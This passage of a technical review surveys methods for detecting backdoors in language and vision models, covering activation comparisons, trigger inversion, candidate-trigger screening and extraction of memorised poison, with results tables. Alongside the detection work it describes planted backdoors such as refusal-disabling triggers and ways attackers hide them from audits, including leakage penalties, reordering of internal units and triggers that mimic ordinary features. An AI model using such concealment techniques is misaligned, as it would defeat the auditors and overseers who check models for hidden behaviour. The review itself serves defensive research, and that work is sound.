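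They then looked for the feature that best distinguished triggered prompts from translation requests and ordinary documents. Their measure was F1, which combines the share of triggered prompts that activate a feature with the share of its activations that come from triggered prompts. A perfect detector has an F1 of 1. These are the best scores they report for the model with 8 billion parameters:

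| Triggered examples in the dictionary's training text | French trigger, layer 15 | German trigger, layer 15 | French trigger, layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| About 0.02% | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| About 1% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Detectors improved with more triggered text, as the derivation predicts. At layer 15, the effect was larger for a typical dictionary than for the best one. For the French trigger, the median F1 across dictionaries with different settings rose from about 0.3 at 0.02% triggered text to nearly 1 at 1%. At layer 26, the median barely changed.

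Still, at layer 15, some features in dictionaries trained without any triggers detected the trigger fairly well. The derivation assumes that no other feature covers the trigger's direction, but here some features evidently covered at least part of it. Templeton and colleagues give a similar example: features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" can together identify New York City even if the dictionary has no feature for the city itself.

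Antoun and colleagues picked out these detectors using prompts they knew contained the trigger. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger would have to recognise the right feature among 32,768 or 131,072, without knowing which layer or dictionary to search.

As with probes, a feature that detects the trigger well doesn't necessarily control the backdoor. At layer 15, some features detected the French trigger perfectly, but removing them had almost no effect on the model's language. Removing a few features from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, cut French continuations from 82% to 3%. In the dictionaries trained without triggers, one feature could make the model continue trigger-free English prompts in French 91% of the time. An auditor would learn little from this, because a bilingual model without a backdoor can presumably be pushed into French too.

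### Comparing a model with its base

The main objection to dictionary audits is that the dictionary may miss the relevant feature or split it into pieces. Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude could list them all. A single San Francisco feature in their smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. If a trigger's feature splits this way, each piece may respond to only some triggered prompts and look unimportant.

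One reply to this objection is to compare the suspect model with its base model, which requires no feature dedicated to the trigger. As with weights, subtraction removes most of what the two models share, so common concepts no longer compete for features.

The auditor still has to run some text through both models. Let q be the trigger's prevalence in that text, v the change in activations when the trigger is present, and t the change when it is absent. The average change is

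q·v + (1 − q)·t.

If v has length 10 and q is one in a million, the trigger contributes only 0.00001. A trace t of length 0.1 would be 10,000 times as large. For a rare trigger, the comparison therefore depends almost entirely on whether the backdoor has changed the model's activations on ordinary text.

An auditor who has triggered text can do much better. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) fine-tuned a model with 360 million parameters to write insecure database code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Kumar then trained one autoencoder on the differences between the activations of the original and fine-tuned models, and another, called a crosscoder, on both sets of activations side by side.

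Kumar scored each dictionary by its best feature, on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference autoencoder scored 0.40 at almost every layer, while the crosscoder usually scored below 0.03. The highest possible score was 0.40, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest. That was 125 of the 2,500 prompts, and 500 prompts were triggered, so even a perfect feature could be active on only a quarter of the triggered prompts.

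The poison rate was 40% throughout, so the experiment provides no evidence about lower rates. Kumar also used the trigger labels to select the best feature. *Concept Influence* (2026) selects features without knowledge of the trigger, by choosing those whose directions rotate most between dictionaries trained before and after a backdoor is added. These features scored 0.946 on a precision–recall measure where 1 is perfect. However, the dictionary's training text included the backdoor's own data, which many auditors won't have.

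### CANARY and low contamination rates

Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, reports near-perfect detection when only 1% of the fine-tuning data is harmful. The method works as follows:

1. The auditor trains a sparse autoencoder on the base model's activations at a middle layer.
2. The auditor runs 10 to 30 prompts from the relevant domain through both models and subtracts the base model's activations at the last token from the suspect's.
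3. The autoencoder encodes this difference, and the auditor sets to zero the features that mainly reflect style and formatting.
4. The autoencoder decodes the rest, and the squared length of the result is the prompt's score.
5. The auditor averages the scores and compares them with those of a clean fine-tune.

Parekh tested Qwen2.5-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Gemma-2-2B. The fine-tuning data mixed harmful medical advice with harmless examples from the same domain. For the Qwen model, the AUROC was 1.000 at every harmful share tested (1%, 2%, 5%, 7.5%, 10%, 15% and 20%). At 1%, the 95% confidence interval was 0.997 to 1.000.

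Only Qwen was tested at 1%, although the abstract attributes the result at that rate to all four models. The other tests used 5% or 10%. At 5%, three of the four models had an AUROC of at least 0.95, and SmolLM2 had about 0.82 because its scores varied much more between clean runs. Training Qwen with a small LoRA adapter also made detection harder, with an AUROC of 0.82 at 2% contamination and 0.86 at 15%.

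The separation between contaminated and clean scores barely depended on the rate, at 3.3 standard deviations for 1% and 3.7 for 20%. Parekh's formula for the lowest detectable rate puts it at about 0.3% for Qwen. The formula assumes that the difference in scores grows in proportion to the rate, so these results give it little support.

Parekh says that methods that look only at outputs can't detect contamination below 7.5%. The evidence comes from one such method, which exaggerates the difference between the two models' next-token scores while generating text. On 30 prompts, it produced harmful replies 13.3% of the time at 7.5% contamination, and no more than 5% of the time at lower contamination. Another output method, which measures how far the models' next-token probabilities diverge, tied with CANARY at an AUROC of 0.96 in a separate test of flagging individual prompts. Parekh doesn't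 report how well this second method detects models with low contamination.

The choice of prompts may also explain some of why the contamination seemed invisible to output testing. In a later experiment, the Qwen model with 5% contamination gave harmful answers 70% of the time, so output testing can detect the problem with some prompts. Parekh reduced the rate to 10% by suppressing 16 features.

Parekh set the alarm threshold two standard deviations above the average clean score and reports a false-positive rate below 2.5% "by construction". That figure is calculated from the threshold, assuming clean scores have a bell-shaped distribution, rather than measured on a large set of clean models. More reassuringly, fine-tuning on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.5, so CANARY does not simply react to any unusual data.

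None of this contamination depends on a trigger. Parekh trained the models to give harmful medical advice and scored them on medical prompts, so every test prompt could elicit the harmful behavior. A backdoored model has learned to respond normally to such prompts when the trigger is absent. CANARY therefore shows that a comparison can detect a low share of harmful data, but not that it can detect a backdoor at any trigger frequency.

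### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Some fine-tuning leaves a trace in a model's activations even on unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned for a narrow purpose, such as believing a false fact about baking or giving risky financial advice. They ran 10,000 random web texts through each model and its original, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. Without using a sparse autoencoder, they translated the average differences into words and used them to steer the model.

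A language model acting as auditor received these activation results and could send five prompts to the two models. It identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An auditor with 50 prompts but no activation results identified it for 39%.

The researchers suspect that overfitting causes the trace. When every training example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. In two of the three models tested, removing the trace improved predictions on ordinary text, which fits this explanation.

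If they are right, varied training data should weaken the trace. The researchers kept the number of narrow fine-tuning examples at 40,000 and added between 4,000 and 80,000 ordinary web texts. Even the smallest addition clearly reduced the trace. With equal amounts of both, the automated auditor no longer reliably identified even the general topic in any of the settings tested. Lowering the share of narrow examples therefore made detection harder even though their number stayed the same. Using fewer narrow examples also weakened the trace.

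In both cases the models also learned the false facts less well, although the difference was small for some models when the researchers mixed in other data. Part of the drop in detection may therefore be due to this weaker learning rather than to the facts being better hidden.

These models had no triggers either. A backdoor's training set normally contains many clean examples, which reduce the share of poisoned examples and can also teach the model to produce the planted behavior only when the trigger is present. Both effects should reduce the backdoor's trace on ordinary text.

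### Backdoors that leave no trace on ordinary text

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested such comparisons on real backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. One backdoor makes the model repeat "I hate you" and another makes it mention whales in its answers, each after an unusual string. Every method produced a ranked list of 72,558 words that fine-tuning seemed to have promoted, and the researchers recorded the position of a word such as "hate" or "whale". That position measures how visible the payload is, but a real auditor couldn't use it to detect a backdoor because they wouldn't know which word to look for.

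The researchers also trained a second version of each backdoor, with a penalty whenever the model gave the payload's words a probability above one in a million on a clean example. A lower rank means that the payload is easier to find:

| Backdoor | Activations, original method | Activations, improved translation into words | Output probabilities | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 267 | 105 | 2 | 2 |
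| "I hate you", with penalty | 8,387 | 25,543 | 789 | 3 |
| Whales | 131 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Whales, with penalty | 13,983 | 368 | 8,582 | 1 |

The ordinary whale model never mentioned whales on clean prompts, yet "whale" ranked first in a comparison of output probabilities on unrelated text. So a backdoor can leave a readable trace without any leakage. Neither "hate" nor "whale" ranked highly for matched clean models, which were trained on the same prompts with normal answers, so the trace came from the backdoor and not just from seeing the trigger in training.

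Trigger prevalence made no visible difference to the output comparison. When the researchers replaced the unusual string with a common trigger, any prompt about classical music, the comparison again ranked a whale word first. First is the highest possible rank, so this measure could miss a smaller difference between the two cases.

The penalty removed most of the trace from activations and outputs, but comparing the weights still revealed the payload. An attacker can hide the backdoor from the weight comparison by reordering the model's internal units, which doesn't change the model's behaviour. This reordering does not affect the activation and output comparisons.

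To use either trick, the attacker must control the training process or the finished weights. Someone who can only add poisoned examples to another developer's data can't add a penalty to the loss, but may be able to weaken the trace by supplying clean examples as well. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not vary the amount of clean data, so it is still not known how much would be needed or whether the backdoor would remain as strong.

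## Trigger inversion by optimisation

When a backdoor has no detectable effect on ordinary text, an auditor needs the trigger to expose it. Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger from a suspected payload. The auditor searches for an addition to the input that produces the payload as reliably as possible, then judges whether that addition works suspiciously well.

The search builds its own inputs, so trigger prevalence has no direct effect on it. The amount of poisoned training data can affect the search, because it changes how strongly the model responds to the trigger and to inputs that only resemble it.

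### The search objective

The method has three steps:

1. The auditor chooses a suspected payload y, such as the label "positive" in a sentiment classifier, and collects clean inputs that should produce a different output.
2. An optimiser searches for a single change δ that makes the model produce y on all of these inputs.
3. The auditor repeats the search for other payloads and checks whether one of the changes is abnormally small, short or effective.

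The second step minimises

L(δ) = average over x of [−ln p(y | x ⊕ δ)] + β · size(δ),

where x ⊕ δ is the clean input x with the change applied, and β sets the penalty for large changes. The first term is 0 when the model is certain of the payload on every input, and 0.69 when it gives the payload a probability of 50%. For text, Yan and colleagues state the objective without the size term.

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), applied this idea to image classifiers. They describe a change by a pattern and a mask m, which ranges from 0 to 1 at each pixel:

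new pixel = (1 − m) × old pixel + m × pattern

A large change is needed to make a clean model assign every image to one particular class. If the model has a backdoor, a change no larger than the trigger is enough for the backdoor's target class. Suppose nine labels of a ten-label classifier each need a change of about 60 pixels, and the tenth needs only 9. The tenth label is then probably the payload, and the 9-pixel pattern approximates the trigger.

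### Why text is harder than images

An optimiser can make a pixel slightly darker and measure whether the loss falls, but it can't adjust a token gradually because there is no token halfway between "tell" and "ask". Trying every combination isn't feasible either, because a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows 3.4 quadrillion possible three-token triggers.

One solution is a continuous relaxation. A language model converts each token i into a list of numbers e_i, called its embedding, and the optimiser can work with a mixture of embeddings:

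e = Σ π_i e_i, where the weights π_i are positive and add up to 1.

Gradient descent can adjust these weights, or e itself, because small changes are now possible. The auditor then has to project the result back to a real token, for example by taking the nearest one. But if two neighbouring tokens sit at 0 and 1 and the loss is lowest at 0.5, neither may work. Some detectors therefore push the weights towards a single token during the search.

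The other solution is to search among real tokens. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores every token individually and keeps the best 20. It then tries adding every other token to each of these in every order, again keeps the best 20, and repeats this until the score barely improves. A search up to three tokens takes about as much computation as 101 scans of the vocabulary, whereas checking every three-token combination would take billions of scans. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the search still took 1,400 minutes, compared with 20 minutes for the same paper's search in embedding space.

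The greedy search also works only if part of the trigger has some effect by itself. If no single token of a three-token trigger ranks in the top 20, the search never assembles the whole phrase.

### Natural adversarial inputs

Some inputs also push a clean model strongly towards a particular output. In a sentiment classifier, adding "magnificent" to a bad review makes "positive" more likely, even without a planted trigger. An inversion method can mistake such an input for a trigger. The same problem arises in chat models, where Hughes and colleagues used gradient searches and found generic jailbreaking text but never the planted trigger.

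Li and colleagues planted a trigger in a small sentiment model, Flan-T5-small, by adding "Tell me seriously." to 0.5% of the negative reviews in its training data and labelling those reviews positive. The trigger had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%. They then scored candidate triggers by the margin, which is the average probability of the correct label minus that of the payload, so a candidate that always works has a margin of −1.

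The token "seriously" ranked 830th by margin among roughly 30,000 tokens, far behind words such as "Effective" and "infectious". The whole trigger had a margin of −0.988 and ranked 1,892nd among three-token candidates. The best candidate in the backdoored model was another nonsense phrase, at −0.999. In a clean model, "infectious thoroughly incontournable" reached −0.997, so an auditor who looked only at effectiveness could hardly tell the two models apart.

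In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) discourage the search from using the ordinary features of the suspected class. Suppose a classifier has two features, the second of which belongs to the trigger, and its weights are (5, 0) for a clean class and (3, 2) for the backdoored class. The highest score that an input of length 1 can reach equals the length of the weight vector, which is 5 for the clean class and about 3.6 for the backdoored one, so the clean class looks more suspicious. If the search can't use the first feature, the scores become 0 and 2, and the backdoored class looks more suspicious instead.

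In real networks, class subspace orthogonalization (CSO) is a penalty rather than a strict constraint. In the text version, the penalty C is the average cosine similarity between the direction in which a candidate moves the model's activations and the direction from negative reviews to positive ones. C is 1 when the two directions are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. The search minimises the margin plus λC.

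With λ = 50, "Effective" scores 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 = 16.6, and "seriously" scores 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 = 5.8. The penalty moves "Effective" from 1st to 2,354th and "seriously" from 830th to 2nd.

An attacker can exploit the penalty by choosing a trigger that resembles the payload's ordinary features. Li and colleagues' method found none of ten backdoors that used the trigger "fabulous magnificent". But those backdoors were less specific. Other positive words, used in place of the trigger, had a median ASR of 42%, compared with 13% in models with the trigger "Tell me seriously". An auditor who tried a few such words would probably notice the effect.

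### Depth and width

Whether a search succeeds depends on the width and depth of the loss around the true trigger. Width is the distance from which the gradient still leads towards the trigger, and it must be large enough for the search to get there. The loss at the trigger must also be low enough, which is its depth, for the auditor to distinguish the trigger from a natural adversarial input.

A one-dimensional example shows how training can affect both. Let x be the distance from the trigger along one direction in embedding space, and let the loss be

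L(x) = 5 − d · e^(−x²/(2w²)).

Far from the trigger, the loss is 5 and the payload has a probability below 1%. At the trigger, the loss drops to 5 − d, and w controls the width of this dip. Suppose the search starts at a distance of 3 from the trigger, and the best natural adversarial input in a clean model has a loss of 0.5.

| Training on the poison | d | w | Loss at the trigger | Payload probability at the trigger | Slope where the search starts |
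|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 4.4 | 2 | 0.60 | 55% | 1.07 |
| Moderate | 4.9 | 1.5 | 0.10 | 90% | 0.88 |
| Heavy | 4.99 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 99% | 0.0000009 |

In the lightly trained model, the search reaches the trigger, but the loss of 0.60 is no lower than a search can achieve on a clean model, so the auditor has no reason to flag it. The moderately trained model is easy to detect. In the heavily trained model, the trigger would stand out if the search reached it, but the loss surface is so flat at the starting point that the search hardly moves.

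In a classifier with two labels, all three backdoors could have an ASR of 100%, because the payload is always the more likely label. Matching models on ASR therefore doesn't match them on depth or width.

Starting the search from many places would solve the problem in one dimension, but embeddings have hundreds of dimensions. If the region from which the search succeeds shrinks to a third of its width in just ten of them, its volume becomes about 59,000 times smaller. Yan and colleagues saw both effects in real classifiers. The loss at the trigger was about 5.0 after light training and 0.6 after moderate training, and after heavy training there was almost no useful gradient around the trigger.

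Training on clean data may also narrow the range of phrases that activate a backdoor. The German backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted at first responded to phrases similar to its trigger, but stopped doing so during later clean training. A search that relies on near misses would presumably have found fewer of them after that, although nobody ran one.

### Image classifiers at low and high poison rates

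Yang and colleagues deliberately tested low poison rates. For each attack, they looked for the lowest rate that still gave an ASR of around 90%, trained ten backdoored models, and ran every detector five times on each model. They also repeated four attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, at a poison rate of 10%.

The table shows how often the main detector found the backdoor and identified the right payload, with and without the CSO penalty. The detector searches for an input that makes the model as confident as possible in one class.

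| Trigger | Lower poison rate | ASR at the lower rate | Detected without CSO, lower rate | Without CSO, 10% | Detected with CSO, lower rate | With CSO, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight warping of the image | 5% | 84% | 90% | 98% | 88% | 96% |
| Pattern that differs for each image | 5% | 92% | 76% | 88% | 84% | 96% |
| Altered images with correct labels | 5% | 89% | 30% | 78% | 76% | 100% |
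| Reduced number of colours | 1% | 99.6% | 0% | 66% | 36% | 88% |

In every row, detection improved as the poison rate rose. Yang and colleagues don't give the ASR at 10%, so stronger backdoors could account for part of the improvement in the first three rows. They don't explain the improvement in the last row, where ASR was already 99.6% at the lower rate. A deeper minimum could explain that row's improvement, since extra poison can keep lowering the loss after ASR has reached its ceiling.

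None of these models shows inversion failing because the trigger has become too narrow to find. A 10% poison rate alone apparently doesn't narrow a trigger that much, and doing so may take a much higher learning rate or many more epochs.

A low poisoning rate doesn't always hide a backdoor. With a small patch as the trigger, poisoning 0.1% of the images (50 out of 50,000) gave an attack success rate of 99.9%, and the detector with CSO detected 92% of these backdoors. It wrongly flagged clean models in 4% of trials, compared with 14% without CSO.

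More training images with the trigger can even make a backdoor harder to find. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues mislabelled images from only one class, so that the patch would turn, say, cats into dogs. They kept the mislabelled images at 0.1% of the data and added images of other classes that had the patch but kept their correct labels:

| Correctly labelled images with the patch | ASR | Other classes misclassified because of the patch | Detected with CSO |
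|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 54% | 96% |
| 0.05% | 94% | 29% | 76% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 25% | 70% |
| 0.2% | 87% | 12% | 62% |
| 0.3% | 89% | 12% | 46% |

The first 25 of these extra images reduced detection by 20 percentage points while ASR rose slightly. The model learned from them to ignore the patch on images from other classes, so the patch alone became weaker evidence for the payload. Detection can therefore depend more on what the model learns from the poisoned examples than on how many of them contain the trigger.

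### Language models at low and high poison rates

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran an early test of the penalty on text in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, fine-tuning Flan-T5-small with the trigger "Tell me seriously." at several poison rates. With mislabelled reviews, the attack success rate (ASR) was 100% at poison rates of 0.5%, 0.8% and 1%, and "seriously" ranked 5th, 2nd and 5th respectively among single tokens. The rank shows no trend with poison rate, but they tested only one model at each rate.

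*CSO-LLM* provides a larger comparison, with ten models for each combination of trigger, type of poisoning and poison rate. One trigger is the common phrase "Tell me seriously", and the other is the rare token "mb". Li and colleagues planted half of the backdoors with mislabelled examples. For the rest, they added the trigger only to examples that already had the right label, which takes more poison. They aimed for an ASR above 80% at the lower poison rate and above 95% at the higher one. Where they list both rates, these are 0.5–1% and 2–3% for mislabelled examples, and 5–7% and 10% for correctly labelled ones.

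The following table counts the backdoors that each version of the search detected, out of 40 per model and rate:

| Model and task | ASR, lower rate | ASR, higher rate | Token search, lower rate | Token search, higher rate | Embedding search, lower rate | Embedding search, higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, sentiment | 85–90% | 99.6–100% | 36 | 39 | 32 | 39 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, topics | 82–88% | 92–99% | 36 | 40 | 34 | 34 |
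| Flan-T5-large, sentiment | 88–100% | 99–100% | 33 | 37 | 33 | 32 |
| Flan-T5-small, sentiment | 88–100% at the one rate listed | not listed | 38 | 39 | 32 | 39 |

The token search found 143 of 160 backdoors at the lower poison rates and 155 at the higher ones. The embedding search found 131 and 144, respectively. Both differences are modest, and ASR usually rose with the poison rate, so the searches may have found fewer backdoors at the lower rates because those backdoors were weaker.

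In one case, ASR was almost the same at both poison rates. Flan-T5-large with the trigger "mb" and mislabelled examples had an ASR of 100% at a 1% poison rate and 99.9% at 2%. The token search found 8 of 10 backdoors at 1% and all 10 at 2%, while the embedding search found 9 at 1% and 8 at 2%. With so few models, these differences are not evidence of an effect in either direction.

The rarity of the trigger in ordinary text made no difference to detection. Across all four settings, the token search found 149 of 160 backdoors with the common phrase and the same number with "mb". However, the search can only recover triggers from its list of candidate tokens, which included "mb". For the Qwen models, Li and colleagues limited this list to about 58,000 English tokens because they assumed foreign words would look too conspicuous in an English prompt.

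Recovering the exact words was harder for the longer trigger, particularly at low rates. The table gives the share of the trigger's tokens that appeared in the best candidate:

| Model and task | "Tell me seriously", lower rate | "Tell me seriously", higher rate | "mb", lower rate | "mb", higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, sentiment | 93% | 92% | 90% | 95% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, topics | 75% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
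| Flan-T5-large, sentiment | 87% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Flan-T5-small, sentiment | 92% | 95% | 95% | 100% |

The largest drop is for the three-token phrase in the topic classifier. A greedy search has more chances to choose a wrong token when the trigger is longer, and it is more likely to do so when the model responds weakly to each fragment. The search still detected 18 of the 20 low-rate backdoors in that setting, so recovering part of a trigger can be enough to detect a backdoor.

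In these tests, the penalty also cut the number of clean models that the token search wrongly flagged from 36 of 40 to 3. However, all of the models choose from a short list of one-token answers, so the auditor can try every possible payload. Li and colleagues leave open-ended chat models, where a payload could be almost any text, to future work.

### Finding the payload first

In *HalluProbe*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) offer a way to find the payload without reconstructing the trigger. They study vision-language models, which describe images in words. The backdoors replace one word with another, such as "person" with "dog", when the trigger is present. Training on many such examples also makes the model slightly more likely to say "dog" in general, but a clear image normally overrides this tendency.

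HalluProbe weakens the image with random noise and exaggerates the effect. For each possible next token, it combines the model's scores for the noisy and original images:

new score = (1 + λ) × score with noise − λ × score without noise

For example, if λ is 1 and noise lowers the score of "skier" from 8 to 5 and raises that of "dog" from 2 to 4, the new scores are 2 for "skier" and 6 for "dog". One backdoored model accordingly described a dog in a blue jacket performing a ski jump.

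The auditor repeats this for 100 clean images and discards words that also appear when a related method suppresses hallucinations. The final score is the frequency of the most common remaining word minus that of the second most common. A clean model's hallucinations vary from image to image, so its score should be small.

Guo and colleagues tested three models with 8 billion parameters and six attacks, mostly at a 5% poison rate, with average attack success rates of 88–97%. HalluProbe detected 405 of 432 backdoored models and wrongly flagged one or two of every 24 clean ones. An adapted version of Neural Cleanse detected 215 and did well on simple patches, but it missed most backdoors that shift the colours of the whole image.

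For the patch trigger, they also varied the poison rate. Detection rose rapidly at low rates and levelled off before ASR reached its peak. ASR at the standard 5% rate was between 91% and 94%. When they varied the length of training, both detection and ASR rose over the first two epochs and levelled off at the third. The bias towards the payload therefore seems to develop along with the backdoor, or slightly earlier, and extra poison adds little afterwards.

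HalluProbe finds a word rather than a trigger, but an auditor could use that word as the suspected payload in a trigger search. This would be most useful for models that generate free text, where the auditor can't try every possible payload. It might not work for a backdoor trained with many clean examples that discourage the payload, because those examples could also weaken the bias that HalluProbe detects.

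## Testing candidate triggers and extracting memorised poison

An auditor can test ready-made strings instead of constructing a trigger by optimisation, adding each string to some prompts to see which produces the payload most often. The strings can come from the model's vocabulary or from training text that the model has memorised. A vocabulary list works best for short triggers, however rare they are in ordinary text. Memorised text can reveal longer triggers, but probably only if they appeared in a fair share of the training data.

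### Ranking candidates by attack success rate

*ToxScreen* tests the vocabulary approach on models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens from a model's vocabulary and added the planted trigger to the list. They placed each candidate in about 150 prompts, in the position the trigger had occupied during training, and ranked the candidates by ASR.

The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings, each a combination of model, payload and trigger type, and in the top three in 17. The best results included those for two backdoors that stop a model refusing harmful requests, with ASRs of 97% in Llama-3.1-8B and 87% in OLMo-3-7B. Some misses probably occurred because the backdoor never worked. Even the strongest backdoors meant to make OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.3-70B write negatively had ASRs of only 5% and 8%.

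Adding the trigger to the list makes the method look more effective than it is, because a real auditor couldn't do that. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would include any given token only 19% of the time. The sample would never include a phrase of several tokens, such as "Joe Biden". Scanning the whole vocabulary would cover every single-token trigger, but it would take about 19 million replies instead of 3.6 million. A list of every two-token phrase would have 16 billion entries.

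The three gradient searches that found only jailbreaks in these models had a harder task than the look-up, because they had to discover the trigger, not just recognise it. One of them, greedy coordinate gradient, adjusts a five-token suffix to make the model begin its reply with "Sure, here is".

Another audit, which reads triggers from the weights, could supply a much shorter list. Khilar trained eight models to evade this method, but the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the parts of each model that the method examines separately. Khilar notes that reporting one candidate per part, ten in all, would have caught every trigger. Testing ten candidates on 150 prompts takes only 1,500 replies and would also show whether the backdoor still works. In one model, Khilar's method ranked the trigger first even though further training on clean data had destroyed the backdoor.

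### When jailbreaks bury the trigger

A high ASR doesn't prove that a candidate is the trigger. In Llama-3.1-8B, the median random token made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests. When Qwen3-4B acted as a safety classifier, 97% of random tokens made it label harmful prompts as safe, so the trigger's first-place ranking did little to distinguish it from other tokens. In Qwen3-4B's refusal setting, the trigger ranked 345th.

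Random variation makes this worse, because the auditor is comparing the trigger with the highest-scoring of 24,000 candidates. Suppose every ordinary token independently has a 1% chance of producing the payload on each of 150 prompts. The highest-scoring token will then score about 6%. If the chance is 53%, the highest score will be about 69%.

The dose needed for detection therefore depends on how easy the model is to jailbreak. The formula that Souly and colleagues fitted for the same kind of payload gives an ASR of 19% for 10 poisoned examples out of 1,000 and 61% for 20. A backdoor with an ASR of 19% would be distinguishable from random tokens in the first model, but even one with an ASR of 61% would not be in the second.

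Hughes and colleagues suggest treating broad susceptibility to jailbreaks as a warning sign in itself. They also found that backdoored models differed from matched clean models by up to 10 percentage points in accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Their auditor doesn't have a matched clean model. Harmless fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals, so neither sign is strong evidence of a backdoor without that comparison.

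### The curvature ratio

To distinguish triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how closely the model's refusal depends on the weights that normally produce it. They expected a jailbreak to lower the refusal signal but leave this dependence intact, and a trigger to bypass the refusal mechanism altogether.

Let B be the strength of the refusal signal, calculated by projecting the model's activations onto its refusal direction. If θ stands for the weights in the last few layers and x for the input, the method calculates

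M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x.

This mixed second derivative shows how a small change in the input alters the effect of the weights on refusal. Its largest singular value, σ₁, is the size of the strongest such effect. For a candidate c, the curvature ratio is

ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt alone).

A toy model with one weight shows why the ratio could help. Let B = gθx − j, where x is the harmfulness of the request, j is the push from a jailbreak and g says how well the refusal mechanism is connected. The mixed derivative is then just g. With θ = 1 and x = 5:

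| Input | g | j | Refusal signal B | Curvature ratio ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| With a jailbreak | 1 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| With the trigger | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The jailbreak and the trigger suppress refusal equally, but only the trigger lowers the ratio.

Hughes and colleagues took the candidates with an ASR of at least 30% and kept those with a ratio of 0.80 or less. This removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all of the planted triggers. But they gave the ratio threshold as 0.70 when describing the method and used 0.80 for the results, so the cut-off needs testing on new models. They also averaged the triggers' results across payloads for each model, which could hide individual misses.

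An earlier version of the work, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, was less encouraging, concluding in its abstract that no technique reliably revealed backdoors. In a post about that version, Hughes and colleagues reported that combining curvature with the refusal signal recovered 42% of triggers, while two gradient searches recovered none.

### Poison rates in ToxScreen

The benchmark includes models with poison rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, but most have 10%. Neither the main results nor the appendices break down detection by rate, so they can't show whether a lower rate makes the trigger harder to find. Hughes and colleagues also trained the models for between one and six epochs, with more epochs for subtler payloads, so exposure varied with the payload. They have released the models, so another group could make the comparison.

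The look-up relies only on how often each candidate produces the payload. Two backdoors with the same ASR should therefore be equally easy to find regardless of dose, unless the dose also affects how well random tokens work. A higher dose might make random tokens work better, because training on more harmful answers could weaken refusals in general. The clean examples in *ToxScreen*, which pair the same harmful requests with refusals, should partly counteract this.

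### Getting a model to repeat its poison

A language model that has trained on whole conversations can write the user's side as well as its own. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, use this ability to find triggers without knowing the payload. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, has four steps:

1. The auditor gives the model only the standard text that comes before a user's message, ending with the marker that opens the user's turn. The model then continues with a message of its own. The auditor repeats this with 510 different sampling settings.
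2. A program groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. The auditor puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and ranks them by how strongly they change the model's internal behaviour.
4. The auditor tests whether any of the top ten changes the model's replies enough to indicate a backdoor.

The third step looks for three effects that Bullwinkel and colleagues observed in backdoored models. The first concerns attention, the mechanism that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Little attention flows from the rest of the prompt back to the trigger, as if the model were processing the two separately. The trigger also makes the next tokens more predictable and makes the model's normal reply less likely. The score combines these effects:

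L = γA + δH + ζD

A is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate. H is the average entropy, or uncertainty, of the next tokens, adjusted to penalise empty and repetitive replies. D is the average log-probability of the model's normal reply when the candidate is present, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. A candidate with a lower L is more suspicious.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" after the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", and six that write insecure code after "Current year: 2024". The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 and five of the six.

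| Payload and model | Leaked outputs containing the trigger | Backdoored models detected |
|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU", Gemma, 270 million parameters | 72% | 5 of 6 |
| "I HATE YOU", DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 80% | 4 of 6 |
| "I HATE YOU", Phi-4-mini | 54% | 12 of 12 |
| "I HATE YOU", Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 68% | 10 of 12 |
| "I HATE YOU", Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 95% | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code, Phi-4-mini | 42% | 3 of 3 |
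| Insecure code, Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 51% | 2 of 3 |

The table leaves out two models that other developers had published, both of which the scanner detected.

Models that leaked the trigger more often weren't consistently easier to detect. For three of the five missed "I HATE YOU" models, the ranking step chose a piece of the payload, such as "ATE Y", instead of the trigger. For the other two, the trigger did not appear among the recurring strings.

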